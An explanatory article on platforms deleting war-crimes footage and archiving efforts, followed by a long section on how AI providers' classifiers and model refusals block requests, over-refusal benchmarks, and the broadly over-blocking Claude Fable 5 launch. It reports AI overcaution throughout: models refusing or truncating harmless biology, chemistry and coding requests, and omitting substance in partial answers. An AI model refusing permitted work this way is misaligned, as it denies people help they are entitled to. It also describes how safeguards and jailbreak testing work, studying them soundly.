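Bellingcat used photographs and videos from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the Russian network VKontakte to link a Russian air-defence brigade to the missile launcher that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Lawyers working on related cases asked for the results more than once. Higgins then found that much of the original material had already gone, and his team spent a significant amount of time looking for other copies. Despite the deletions, a Dutch court that tried four men in their absence convicted three of them of murder in November 2022.

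On 28 July 2019 Nick Waters, another Bellingcat investigator, found a high-definition video of a 2015 air strike in Sabr Valley, Yemen, which Amnesty International believed had killed at least 55 civilians. It showed the bomb falling, the bodies of children, and enough of the landscape to identify the location. Waters had seen photographs of the children before, but none taken at the scene. He sent the link to a colleague, who watched the video. It had been online for several years, but when Waters tried to watch it again the next day, it was gone.

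"Maybe us watching it triggered the algorithm that took it down?" Waters wondered. An acquaintance who asked YouTube on his behalf could not disclose how the video was removed, and said only that it was "certainly not completely random". Waters never got a copy from YouTube, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive, a sister project of the Syrian Archive, had saved one.

### What the known cases leave out

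Some videos disappear because the people who posted them take them down, not because a filter does. In September 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video that it said showed the destruction of a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, watched it and recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. In November 2016 the journalist Azmat Khan asked the coalition about the video, and the coalition took it down. Khan and a colleague had kept a copy, which became central to their investigation of civilian deaths in more than 100 air strikes.

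Outsiders can seldom tell who removed a video or why. In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the social media links in its own reports and found 619 that no longer worked. For some, only a message such as "Video unavailable" appeared, which could mean that the platform had removed the video or that the uploader had deleted it or made it private. Christoph Koettl of Amnesty International once received a link to a video of what his source described as an unlawful killing in Nigeria, but the video was gone when he clicked. YouTube told him it could not restore the video. A spokesperson later told The Intercept that in such situations the company has to respect the original poster's wishes.

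Removals also began long before the classifier. Supporters and opponents of the Syrian government reported each other's videos to try to get them removed, and YouTube closed some channels as a result. In January 2014 a Syrian media activist, Abdulsalam, photographed the aftermath of a barrel-bomb attack on a bakery in al-Bab and uploaded the pictures to Facebook, partly because he feared losing his camera or computer. Facebook removed them seven months later after users complained that they were too gory. By then Islamic State had stormed the town and his hard drive had burned.

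Those photographs are among the clearest examples of permanent loss. Human Rights Watch had been investigating a pattern of attacks on bakeries and could no longer enter the area safely. Its researcher Ole Solvang never saw the photographs but said such material could become important evidence in a trial, a claim that no trial has tested.

Human Rights Watch, The Intercept, and Al Jaloud and colleagues name no prosecution that failed because a platform had deleted a video. But someone familiar with the UN's investigation of Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that losing access to Facebook posts could halt parts of it. A European police officer said he was "constantly being confronted with possible crucial evidence" that he could no longer reach.

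This is weak evidence that no case has suffered. An investigator who never learns of a video does not open a case, and so has no failure to report. The same officer said that people who see a video before it disappears usually mention it elsewhere, and he can then ask the company for it. If a filter blocks the video during upload, it may leave no trace.

The best-known cases also understate the loss. We can describe the Sabr Valley video in detail only because a copy survived, and we can't do the same for videos that disappeared before any investigator saw them. But a count of missing videos exaggerates the loss of usable evidence. Many videos show the same event, and only a small fraction of wartime footage meets the standards of a criminal court, as *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory* (Gribanova, 2025) points out. Al Khatib, who was better placed than almost anyone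 to estimate the damage, told Scripps News, "We don't know. We think it's quite big."

### Copies outside the platforms

Investigators do not have to depend on the platforms if someone downloads the footage before it is removed. Al Khatib founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to do this, after repeatedly hearing from people who had lost cameras, phones and Facebook accounts. In 2017 it had six staff and a budget of $96,000, some of it from Google. It is now part of Mnemonic, a non-profit that also runs archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. Rights CoLab says Mnemonic holds more than 15 million items.

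Mnemonic also verifies and organises what it collects. Its database of chemical attacks in Syria includes 861 videos, most of them from YouTube, and documents 212 attacks between 2012 and 2018, by Mnemonic's count. Human Rights Watch and seven other organisations had confirmed at least 85. Mnemonic can compare its copies with what is still online and ask platforms to reverse removals. By 2020 it had helped get about 650,000 items reinstated.

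SBS's *Saving history* reports that French authorities used the archive when they sought arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, and three others over chemical attacks near Damascus in 2013. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had immunity as a serving head of state when judges issued it, not because of any objection to the footage.

A copy is useful in court only if someone can show where it came from. Two European police officers told Human Rights Watch that their system downloads the web page, records the time, computes an exact hash and adds a digital signature. Any change to a file changes its exact hash, which makes these hashes easy for propagandists to evade but useful for detecting tampering. If a court computes the hash again years later and gets the same result, nobody has changed the file since the officer saved it. The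 hash does not prove that the original video was genuine, so investigators still have to compare landmarks, weapons and other recordings, as Human Rights Watch did with the Yemeni cluster bombs.

An outside archive cannot copy everything a prosecutor may need. It can save a video and whatever the public page displays, but only the platform has the account records that show who uploaded the video and from where. Attorps had to get his upload times from YouTube. Two investigators told Human Rights Watch that they needed such user data as well as the content. An archive also cannot save videos that a filter blocked before publication, because only the platform has them.

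### Keeping what the platform removes

A platform can remove a post from public view and still keep the file, as Facebook did in Myanmar in 2018. It removed hundreds of pages and accounts after the army's campaign against the Rohingya minority drove more than 740,000 people into Bangladesh. The army and its supporters had used Facebook to spread hatred, so there was good reason to act quickly, but the same posts could help show who had planned the attacks and with what intent. Facebook said it had preserved the data, and in August 2020 it announced that it had given some of it to the UN body collecting evidence on Myanmar.

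Companies decide how long to keep most of the content they remove. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that the period depends on the type of abuse. If the police ask, it will hold material for 90 days while they obtain a formal order. Human Rights Watch knew of cases where Facebook had kept removed posts for much longer, and of one where YouTube restored a video after two years. But an investigator who starts work five years after a massacre cannot count on either company still having the evidence.

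American law already requires companies to preserve the images of child sexual abuse that they remove. A company that finds such an image must take it down, keep a copy for a year, and send another to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, with details of the file and the user. The retention period was 90 days until Congress extended it in 2024. The Center may keep its copy indefinitely. It adds a hash of the image to a shared list and alerts the police in the relevant country.

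The model fits war footage only in part. Possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, whatever the reason, so a company can remove and report it without considering context. The meaning of war footage depends on context, and the people who have it have usually done nothing wrong. Even with abuse images, the Center has sometimes added hashes that did not belong on its list and wrongly alerted the police, a child protection worker told Human Rights Watch. Such errors can put an innocent user under surveillance, and a similar mistake about a war video could reveal to a government who had filmed its soldiers.

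The EU's terrorist-content regulation requires companies to preserve only some of the material they remove. A company must keep material for six months if it removed it because of an official order or "specific measures" that an authority required. It keeps the material for appeals and for investigating terrorist offences, and may have to keep it longer if proceedings are still under way. The regulation does not mention war crimes as a reason to preserve material.

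Most removals fall outside this duty. It doesn't apply to referrals, which far outnumber orders, or to content that companies filter out on their own initiative. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube took down about 257,000 videos worldwide for promoting violence or violent extremism, about 75 times the number of orders that EU authorities issued between July 2023 and October 2026. Six months is also far too short for the ICC, unless an investigator already knows what to ask for.

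When a company does keep the data, the law may stop it from sharing them. In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of breaking the Genocide Convention. The Gambia's lawyers used Myanmar officials' Facebook posts as evidence of genocidal intent. In June 2020 The Gambia asked a US court to make Facebook hand over posts and messages it had removed, along with records of its internal investigations. The request relied on a US law that lets parties to foreign cases seek evidence in the United States.

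Facebook objected that another law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids online services from disclosing what their users have written. The Act has exceptions, including one for American police with a search warrant, but a foreign government suing another government cannot get one. The question in The Gambia's case was whether the law should protect posts that had been public and that Facebook itself had taken down. A magistrate judge sided with The Gambia in September 2021, but a district judge overturned that decision in December.

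The ICC, human rights groups and journalists face the same obstacle. Twitter cited the Act in 2020 when it refused to give Human Rights Watch copies of the deleted tweets that the group had relied on in its reports. The ICC can ask a member country's police to request data on its behalf, but requests to American companies through the usual treaties can take years. Longer retention would therefore not be enough unless the law also changed to let courts without American warrants obtain the material.

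### Who should hold the archive

Proposals for a permanent solution usually involve an "evidence locker", a secure store for posts that the public can no longer see. *Digital Lockers* (2021), from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sorts archives into five models and weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each. According to Majalla, existing vaults for material such as terrorist propaganda or trafficked antiquities differ in who holds the content, who submits it, who has access, and whether the law compels companies to preserve it.

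Human Rights Watch wants an independent body outside government that would work like a research library with restricted access. Investigators, journalists, academics and local human rights groups could apply to use it. Unlike the American child protection centre, it would have no automatic duty to alert the police. This matters because the government that receives such an alert may itself have committed the crime.

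Alexa Koenig, then the Berkeley centre's director, told Thompson in a 2022 interview for *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence* that some ICC judges would prefer to receive material straight from the company, with its technical data intact and a clear record of everyone who has handled it. An independent body would add another party to that record, but it might know more than a social media company about handling evidence lawfully.

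Privacy is the most serious objection. Uploaders may have deleted a video because it put them in danger, and the people in it may never have agreed to appear. A store of such footage would be useful to a government hunting for witnesses. Mnemonic has as strong an interest as anyone in recovering removed videos, but it opposes preserving everything because of these risks. It favours clear limits on what platforms keep and a simpler way for the ICC and the UN to request specific items.

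Koenig said campaigners had once imagined a single collection open to everyone, but lawyers hated the idea because some of the material "could really get people killed". She described a move towards separate archives: a public one for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence, and one for researchers studying how propaganda spreads. Copyright and national security also complicate the work, and companies have no legal obligation to act as a repository. To fund the archives, Koenig suggested an endowment from the companies and some large governments.

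A locker would need a way to choose what goes in, and "war crime" is hardly easier to define for a machine than "terrorist content". Majalla suggests starting with clear cases such as mass killings and chemical attacks. Koenig thought the practical course was to set dates and a region, such as Ukraine since the invasion, and keep for longer whatever the filters removed there for graphic violence. Companies could use their existing classifier to decide what to save, so they would need no new detection system. But this would also save a great deal of footage of private suffering that no court will ever need, and it would not save anything the classifier missed.

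Interest in preserving this evidence peaked after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022, four members of the US Congress asked the heads of YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Meta to preserve possible evidence of war crimes. DW's *How to Preserve Digital Evidence from War and Conflict Zones?* called for a legal duty to keep removed war footage and for common standards for archiving it.

### Progress by 2026

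Campaigners were still asking for such a duty in November 2025, when Gribanova proposed adding one to the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. If a platform removed a post showing a possible war crime, the post would automatically go into encrypted storage. International courts, UN investigators and national prosecutors could gain access, but a government that had asked for the removal could not. A UN body would decide which kinds of material to keep during a conflict, and companies that didn't comply would be fined. Unlike Human Rights Watch's plan, the proposal gives no access to journalists or human rights groups. This restriction protects witnesses but makes investigation somewhat harder, because those excluded often discover the crimes that prosecutors later take up.

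The war in Gaza had made the proposal more urgent. Gribanova cites 1,050 cases, recorded by Human Rights Watch in the war's early weeks, in which Instagram and Facebook removed or restricted content about the conflict. The count does not show how many of these posts contained evidence of a crime.

Independent groups have made more progress than legislators. Mnemonic helped to launch the Ukrainian Archive in 2022, and an Austrian radio feature, ORF's *Ukrainian Archive* (2026), covered it in July 2026. Other archivists are collecting footage from Gaza, and some don't restrict access at all. The campaigning website Archive Genocide lets anyone search and download more than 156,000 videos and photographs from Gaza and the West Bank. Widespread copying makes this material hard for a platform to erase, but it also means nobody can withdraw a clip that turns out to endanger the person who filmed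 it.

Funding remains a weakness of preservation efforts. In September 2025 Bernard Duhaime, the UN's special rapporteur on truth and justice, warned that governments and international bodies still treated preserving evidence as an afterthought and often left it out of their funding plans, according to Scoop's *States Must Prioritise Documentation In Transitional Justice Processes* (2025). Small archives therefore do much of the work of saving material removed by companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

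Witnesses can also avoid the platforms from the start by using the eyeWitness app, which the International Bar Association founded. It records footage securely so that investigators and courts can use it. The app passed 100,000 items in October 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. A witness who uses it does not depend on YouTube to keep the only copy. But the app cannot capture evidence like the al-Werfalli videos, because killers who want an audience post their footage on social media.

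## How AI models block requests

Suppose a pharmacy student asks an AI model how ricin, the poison in castor beans, damages human cells. Textbooks explain this, so the model should answer. But in a current AI product, a classifier may block the question when it arrives, the model may refuse to answer, or a classifier may cut the answer off partway through. If a classifier flags the exchange, the provider may also count that against the student's account. A terrorist-content filter checks finished videos, but an AI provider's filters also have to check answers while the model is still writing them.

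### From question to answer

The input classifier scores the student's message before the model replies. Running a large classifier on every message would take a lot of compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic both screen traffic first with one that needs less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's first classifier checks only whether a message relates to biology. The ricin question would therefore go to a slower, more careful classifier.

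Anthropic's first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes very little computation to run because it uses numbers the main model already computes while processing the text. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to another check rather than a block.

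If the question gets through, the main model either answers or refuses. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse similar requests. The model does this as it generates its response, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and must retrain the model or edit its instructions to change what it refuses.

The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version that produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. One misleading phrase can therefore cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic's 2026 system makes this rarer by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, and it also reads the answer together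 with the question. Even so, the student might get two paragraphs of cell biology followed by an error message.

Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as repeated flags from one user, and can reveal persistent misuse that isn't visible in any single message. But a toxicologist who triggers the filters every day may look much like a persistent attacker, just as an archive of war footage looked like a propagandist under YouTube's three-strikes rule. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI announced several safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and narrower access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

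Each extra layer adds its own mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and found that together they wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% that their separate error rates had suggested. The model dates from 2023, and no company would sell a product that refused so much, but an operator who tests each layer separately could also underestimate how often the layers together refuse harmless requests.

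### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", or list of rules. Sharma and colleagues give examples from a constitution about chemical weapons. Under its rules, a model may list common medications, describe household chemicals and explain high-school chemistry, but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals, purify them or produce more of them.

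Engineers give the list to a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. This model writes requests for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model discards any refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples to make them more varied, and Anthropic adds ordinary harmless material from contractors. Finally, engineers train a classifier to predict whether each example is harmful.

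With this method, a company can respond to a new danger by editing a document, without first collecting thousands of real examples. The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. If the allowed list omits antidotes, the training data will contain few harmless questions about poisons, and the classifier may learn to treat any mention of poison as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues considered the allowed categories essential for limiting over-refusal, and greatly expanded them after an early version blocked too much.

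The training examples can also differ from what people actually type. A classifier trained on synthetic requests learns from another model's approximations of what a chemist or a student would ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

The last step is to choose the thresholds. For its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its tests while keeping wrongful blocks below fixed limits. One limit was 5% of single messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic therefore decided in advance how much over-blocking it would accept on the collections it used for the calculation.

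### Why alarming words cause errors

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program, to show how a harmless request can resemble a violent one. They trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for prompts that only looked harmful also rose above 20%.

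Their explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's response to others, roughly in proportion to how similar the prompts are in the model's internal calculations. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes are very similar by this measure, and ordinary safety training does little to separate them. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% during training even for ordinary prompts, such as a request to explain how hurricanes form.

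Training a model on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" makes it refuse more harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of the same small model on different versions of the same refusals. In one test of harmless prompts that sound alarming, the copy trained on a stock apology followed by an explanation answered 39%, while the copy trained on the explanation alone answered 71%. A stock apology is the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever certain words appear, whereas an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the request. The copy trained on explanations alone also answered slightly more of the harmful prompts in one of two sets, 6% compared with 2%.

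Separate classifiers also react to superficial features, and not only to words. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that long, complicated instructions and encoded text can trigger the filters, as can git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. Anthropic had trained its classifiers to block messages that use encoding to hide their meaning, and a commit hash can look like one, so a programmer who has never asked about chemistry can set off a filter against chemical weapons.

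### What happens after a flag

With a hard block, the user gets an error message instead of an answer. The user can't tell which word caused the block, or whether the problem was in the question or the unfinished answer. If a program sent the request as one step in a longer job, the whole job may stop. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggests rewording the message, explaining its purpose, switching to an older model or sending feedback. Vetted researchers can ask for special access.

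If the model gives reasons for a refusal, the student can at least see why it refused, and can clarify if it has mistaken a question about treating poisoning for one about causing it. Asking the same question again is less likely to help. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six models had refused and gave them to the same models four more times. The models usually refused again, although the exact figures depended heavily on how Jordan scored borderline replies.

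The model can also answer part of a request. In 2025 OpenAI adopted an approach it calls safe completion, in which the model is meant to give as much help as it safely can. Older models either complied or refused. With safe completion, the student might get a full account of how ricin acts on cells, without any detail about preparing it. A separate classifier can't do this, because it can only stop a request or send it elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

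A user who gets a partial answer may not notice what is missing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research prompts. The models refused harmless prompts 20% of the time. In another 18% of cases, they answered with caveats and left out something substantial, or steered the user towards a different task. Counting only refusals would make most of that 18% look like successes.

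Fallback gives the user a complete answer from a less capable model. Sonnet 4.5 users could choose to continue with the older Claude Sonnet 4, while Claude Fable 5's system makes the switch automatically. The pharmacy student would probably be unaffected, since an older model can explain ricin well enough. But a researcher working on a problem that older models get wrong would get no benefit from having the newest one.

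Human review is the normal safeguard for a flagged video, but it is hard to apply to a conversation because a reviewer would need to read a private exchange, understand the science and decide while the user waits. The options that Anthropic lists for Sonnet 4.5 do not include human review. Feedback may improve the filter for later users, but it does not get the student an answer.

### How researchers test for over-refusal

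To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model prompts that they consider harmless and count how many it refuses. XSTest, the first test designed for this purpose, appeared in 2023 and has 250 hand-written prompts that sound dangerous but are not. OR-Bench, which followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts, tested 32 models and found that those with stricter safety behaviour also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests.

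By 2026 XSTest had become so easy that it no longer distinguished the leading models. In August Jordan ran six models on ten public collections of prompts, and counted a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words. It also shows the prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer test.

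| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by the classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

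On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for about 74% of Claude Opus 5's apparent over-refusal. Opus 5 itself wrote the fewest refusals of the six models, but it ranks fourth fewest when the classifier's blocks are included. Retraining the model to be less cautious could remove only about a quarter of its failures on this test, and Anthropic would have to change the classifier to remove the rest.

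Other companies relied much less than Anthropic on separate blocks. Across all 7,664 prompts, some of them truly harmful, Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 requests to Opus 5, of which 517 were labeled harmless. OpenAI's system blocked 146 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's blocked 57 to its two models combined. A user sees only that the product did not answer, but Jordan could distinguish these blocks from the models' own refusals because each company's programming interface returns a code that indicates why a response ended.

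Refusals that models write are hard to count accurately. A common shortcut is to search for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". On Jordan's prompts, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, compared with the judges' 21%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. It put Opus 5's rate at 7%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally.

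Doing well on XSTest is also weak evidence of doing well elsewhere. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares older tests with newly generated prompts. Models ranked similarly on OR-Bench and the new prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. XSTest showed a weak negative correlation with the new prompts. On the new prompts, as in 2024, models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models most often refused harmless prompts about hate and discrimination (16%) and sensitive history and politics (13%), and much less often refused those about illegal activities (3%).

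### Two tests of biology, two different answers

In biology, results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts, including 144 that the researchers thought a model should answer for anyone. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144, but Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 76%. The two Claude models' mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. Both were also among the best at refusing prompts the researchers considered risky.

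RefusalBench found much more over-blocking. Its harmless prompts ask for help designing proteins, such as one that binds tightly to a well-known human protein. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 92% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%. GPT-5.5 refused 58%, though it had answered almost every harmless prompt in BioTIER. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%.

The two results are compatible because the harmless questions in BioTIER are mostly short and conceptual, while those in RefusalBench ask for working methods. Among Anthropic's models, the refusal rate in RefusalBench rose as the tasks became more practical, from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme, although every target was a harmless human protein. Weidener and colleagues work for a scientific company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, so they have a commercial interest in fewer refusals.

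They argue that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. They prefer Youden's J, which is the share of dual-use prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Grok 4.20 scored 0.79 because it refused 82% of dual-use prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23 because it refused every dual-use prompt but also 77% of harmless ones. Opus 4.5 also refused every dual-use prompt, but it refused less than half as many harmless ones as Opus 4.7.

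This score is also biased. The dual-use prompts concern dangerous pathogens and toxins but describe legitimate research, so a model scores higher for refusing a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. BioTIER similarly counts refusal as correct for 149 dual-use prompts when the user is a member of the general public, although the researchers would let verified scientists have the answers. Someone who thinks this research should be open to everyone would count many of those refusals as over-blocking.

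Results can also go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on 2 July. The share of risky prompts that it refused rose from 46% to 74%, and by July nearly all the refusals came from Google's surrounding system. The share of harmless prompts that it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. This suggests that a company can strengthen its safeguards without blocking much more harmless work, but the 144 harmless prompts might not show whether the model became less useful to people who need detailed procedures.

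### Rates in real traffic

Anthropic has published how many refusals its Constitutional Classifiers add on real traffic. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the last from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Version | Forbidden subject | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | The same | Claude.ai | About 1.74% refused |
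| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Successor, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 0.05% of queries flagged |

The prototype's 44% rate resulted from putting resistance to attacks ahead of everything else, and Anthropic called it impractical. The later rates are low enough that most users would never notice the filter. The 0.38-point increase is a rough estimate because it corresponds to only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

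The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although Cunningham and colleagues present the second as a large improvement on the first. The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations for a filter about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries that a broader filter flagged in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic also rebuilt its older design for comparison, and that version refused 0.073% of production queries. On this fairer comparison, the new system flags about a third fewer queries. Two intermediate designs flagged even fewer, at just under 0.04%.

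Like Fable 5's launch figure, the 0.05% includes justified flags as well as wrongful ones, so it doesn't show how many were wrongful. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous, a million queries would contain 10 dangerous ones and produce 500 flags, at least 490 of them wrong. If one in 2,000 were dangerous, all 500 flags could be correct.

OpenAI and Google provide less information for comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, describes unjustified refusals as low, and so does *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a later model. The scores come from automated tests and show the change from an earlier model. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra also compares it with a predecessor. Without the earlier model's rate, nobody can tell whether such an improvement leaves the newer model above or below Anthropic's 0.05%.

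Benchmark results can't fill this gap, because benchmark designers deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 safeguards on six small open models and found consistently more over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark than on 1,000 real, safe user queries. Results can also differ between two collections of real conversations. One of Anthropic's designs flagged 0.038% of the company's own traffic at thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

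An average over all traffic can be just as misleading about how often a filter blocks an individual user. If one query in 1,000 asked for help designing a protein, and a filter wrongly blocked 77% of those queries and nothing else, it would block 0.077% of all traffic, close to the rates Anthropic reports. A protein designer would still lose about three in four requests.

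## Claude Fable 5: a launch with deliberately wide blocking

The filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged very little traffic, partly because it covered only a few kinds of weapon. By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block a great deal of harmless work, and it said so publicly. No other AI developer's decision to over-block is as well documented, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

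### Why the filters were so wide

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and maintain critical software. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the company considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Axios reported that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write attack code for an already disclosed Windows flaw.

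Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, is the same underlying model with different safeguards, and approved organisations got it without the cybersecurity filters. Fable 5's system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

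Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It worried that well-funded attackers might seek help with dangerous research, and that the model could now do real scientific work. One of its tests involved a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it described the launch setting as "almost all biology queries blocked".

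Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These tests measured how well the safeguards resisted attacks. The launch announcement gave no separate figure for how often they blocked harmless requests, only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions overall.

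### How a safety margin works

A safety margin compensates for a classifier's uncertainty. Suppose every request has a true danger from 1 to 10, anything from 7 upwards is dangerous, and the classifier's score can be off by two points either way. If the operator blocks scores of 7 and above, a request with a true danger of 7 may score 5 and get through. Blocking scores of 5 and above stops every dangerous request, but it also stops some requests with a true danger of only 3 or 4.

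The margin therefore has to be as wide as the classifier's largest possible error. If retraining cut that error to one point, the operator could block every request scoring 6 or higher and still catch everything dangerous. Real classifiers have no fixed limit on their errors, and attackers word their requests to lower the score, so a margin reduces misses but doesn't eliminate them.

In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, divided into four categories.

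| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
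| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, teaching | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

Anthropic acknowledges that even the prohibited category includes techniques defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software. It blocks these techniques because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

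High-risk dual use raises the same problem as the Islamic State clip that both a supporter and a museum might upload. A consultant hired by a bank to break into its network may type exactly what a criminal would type. Better training could help the classifier block less debugging and patching, but the classifier still could not tell from the request alone which of the two had sent it. Someone has to check the user's identity, as Anthropic does for some security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program.

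At launch, the biology filter blocked nearly the whole subject, and Anthropic planned to work out the exceptions later. For security, Anthropic already had a detailed idea of which work it wanted to allow.

### What users encountered

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

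The safeguards also affected Anthropic's own benchmark results. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on any computer-use or business-workflow task in which the safeguards intervened. These benchmarks measure office work unrelated to weapons or hacking. Anthropic did not report how many tasks this affected, but it said the interventions probably lowered the model's scores.

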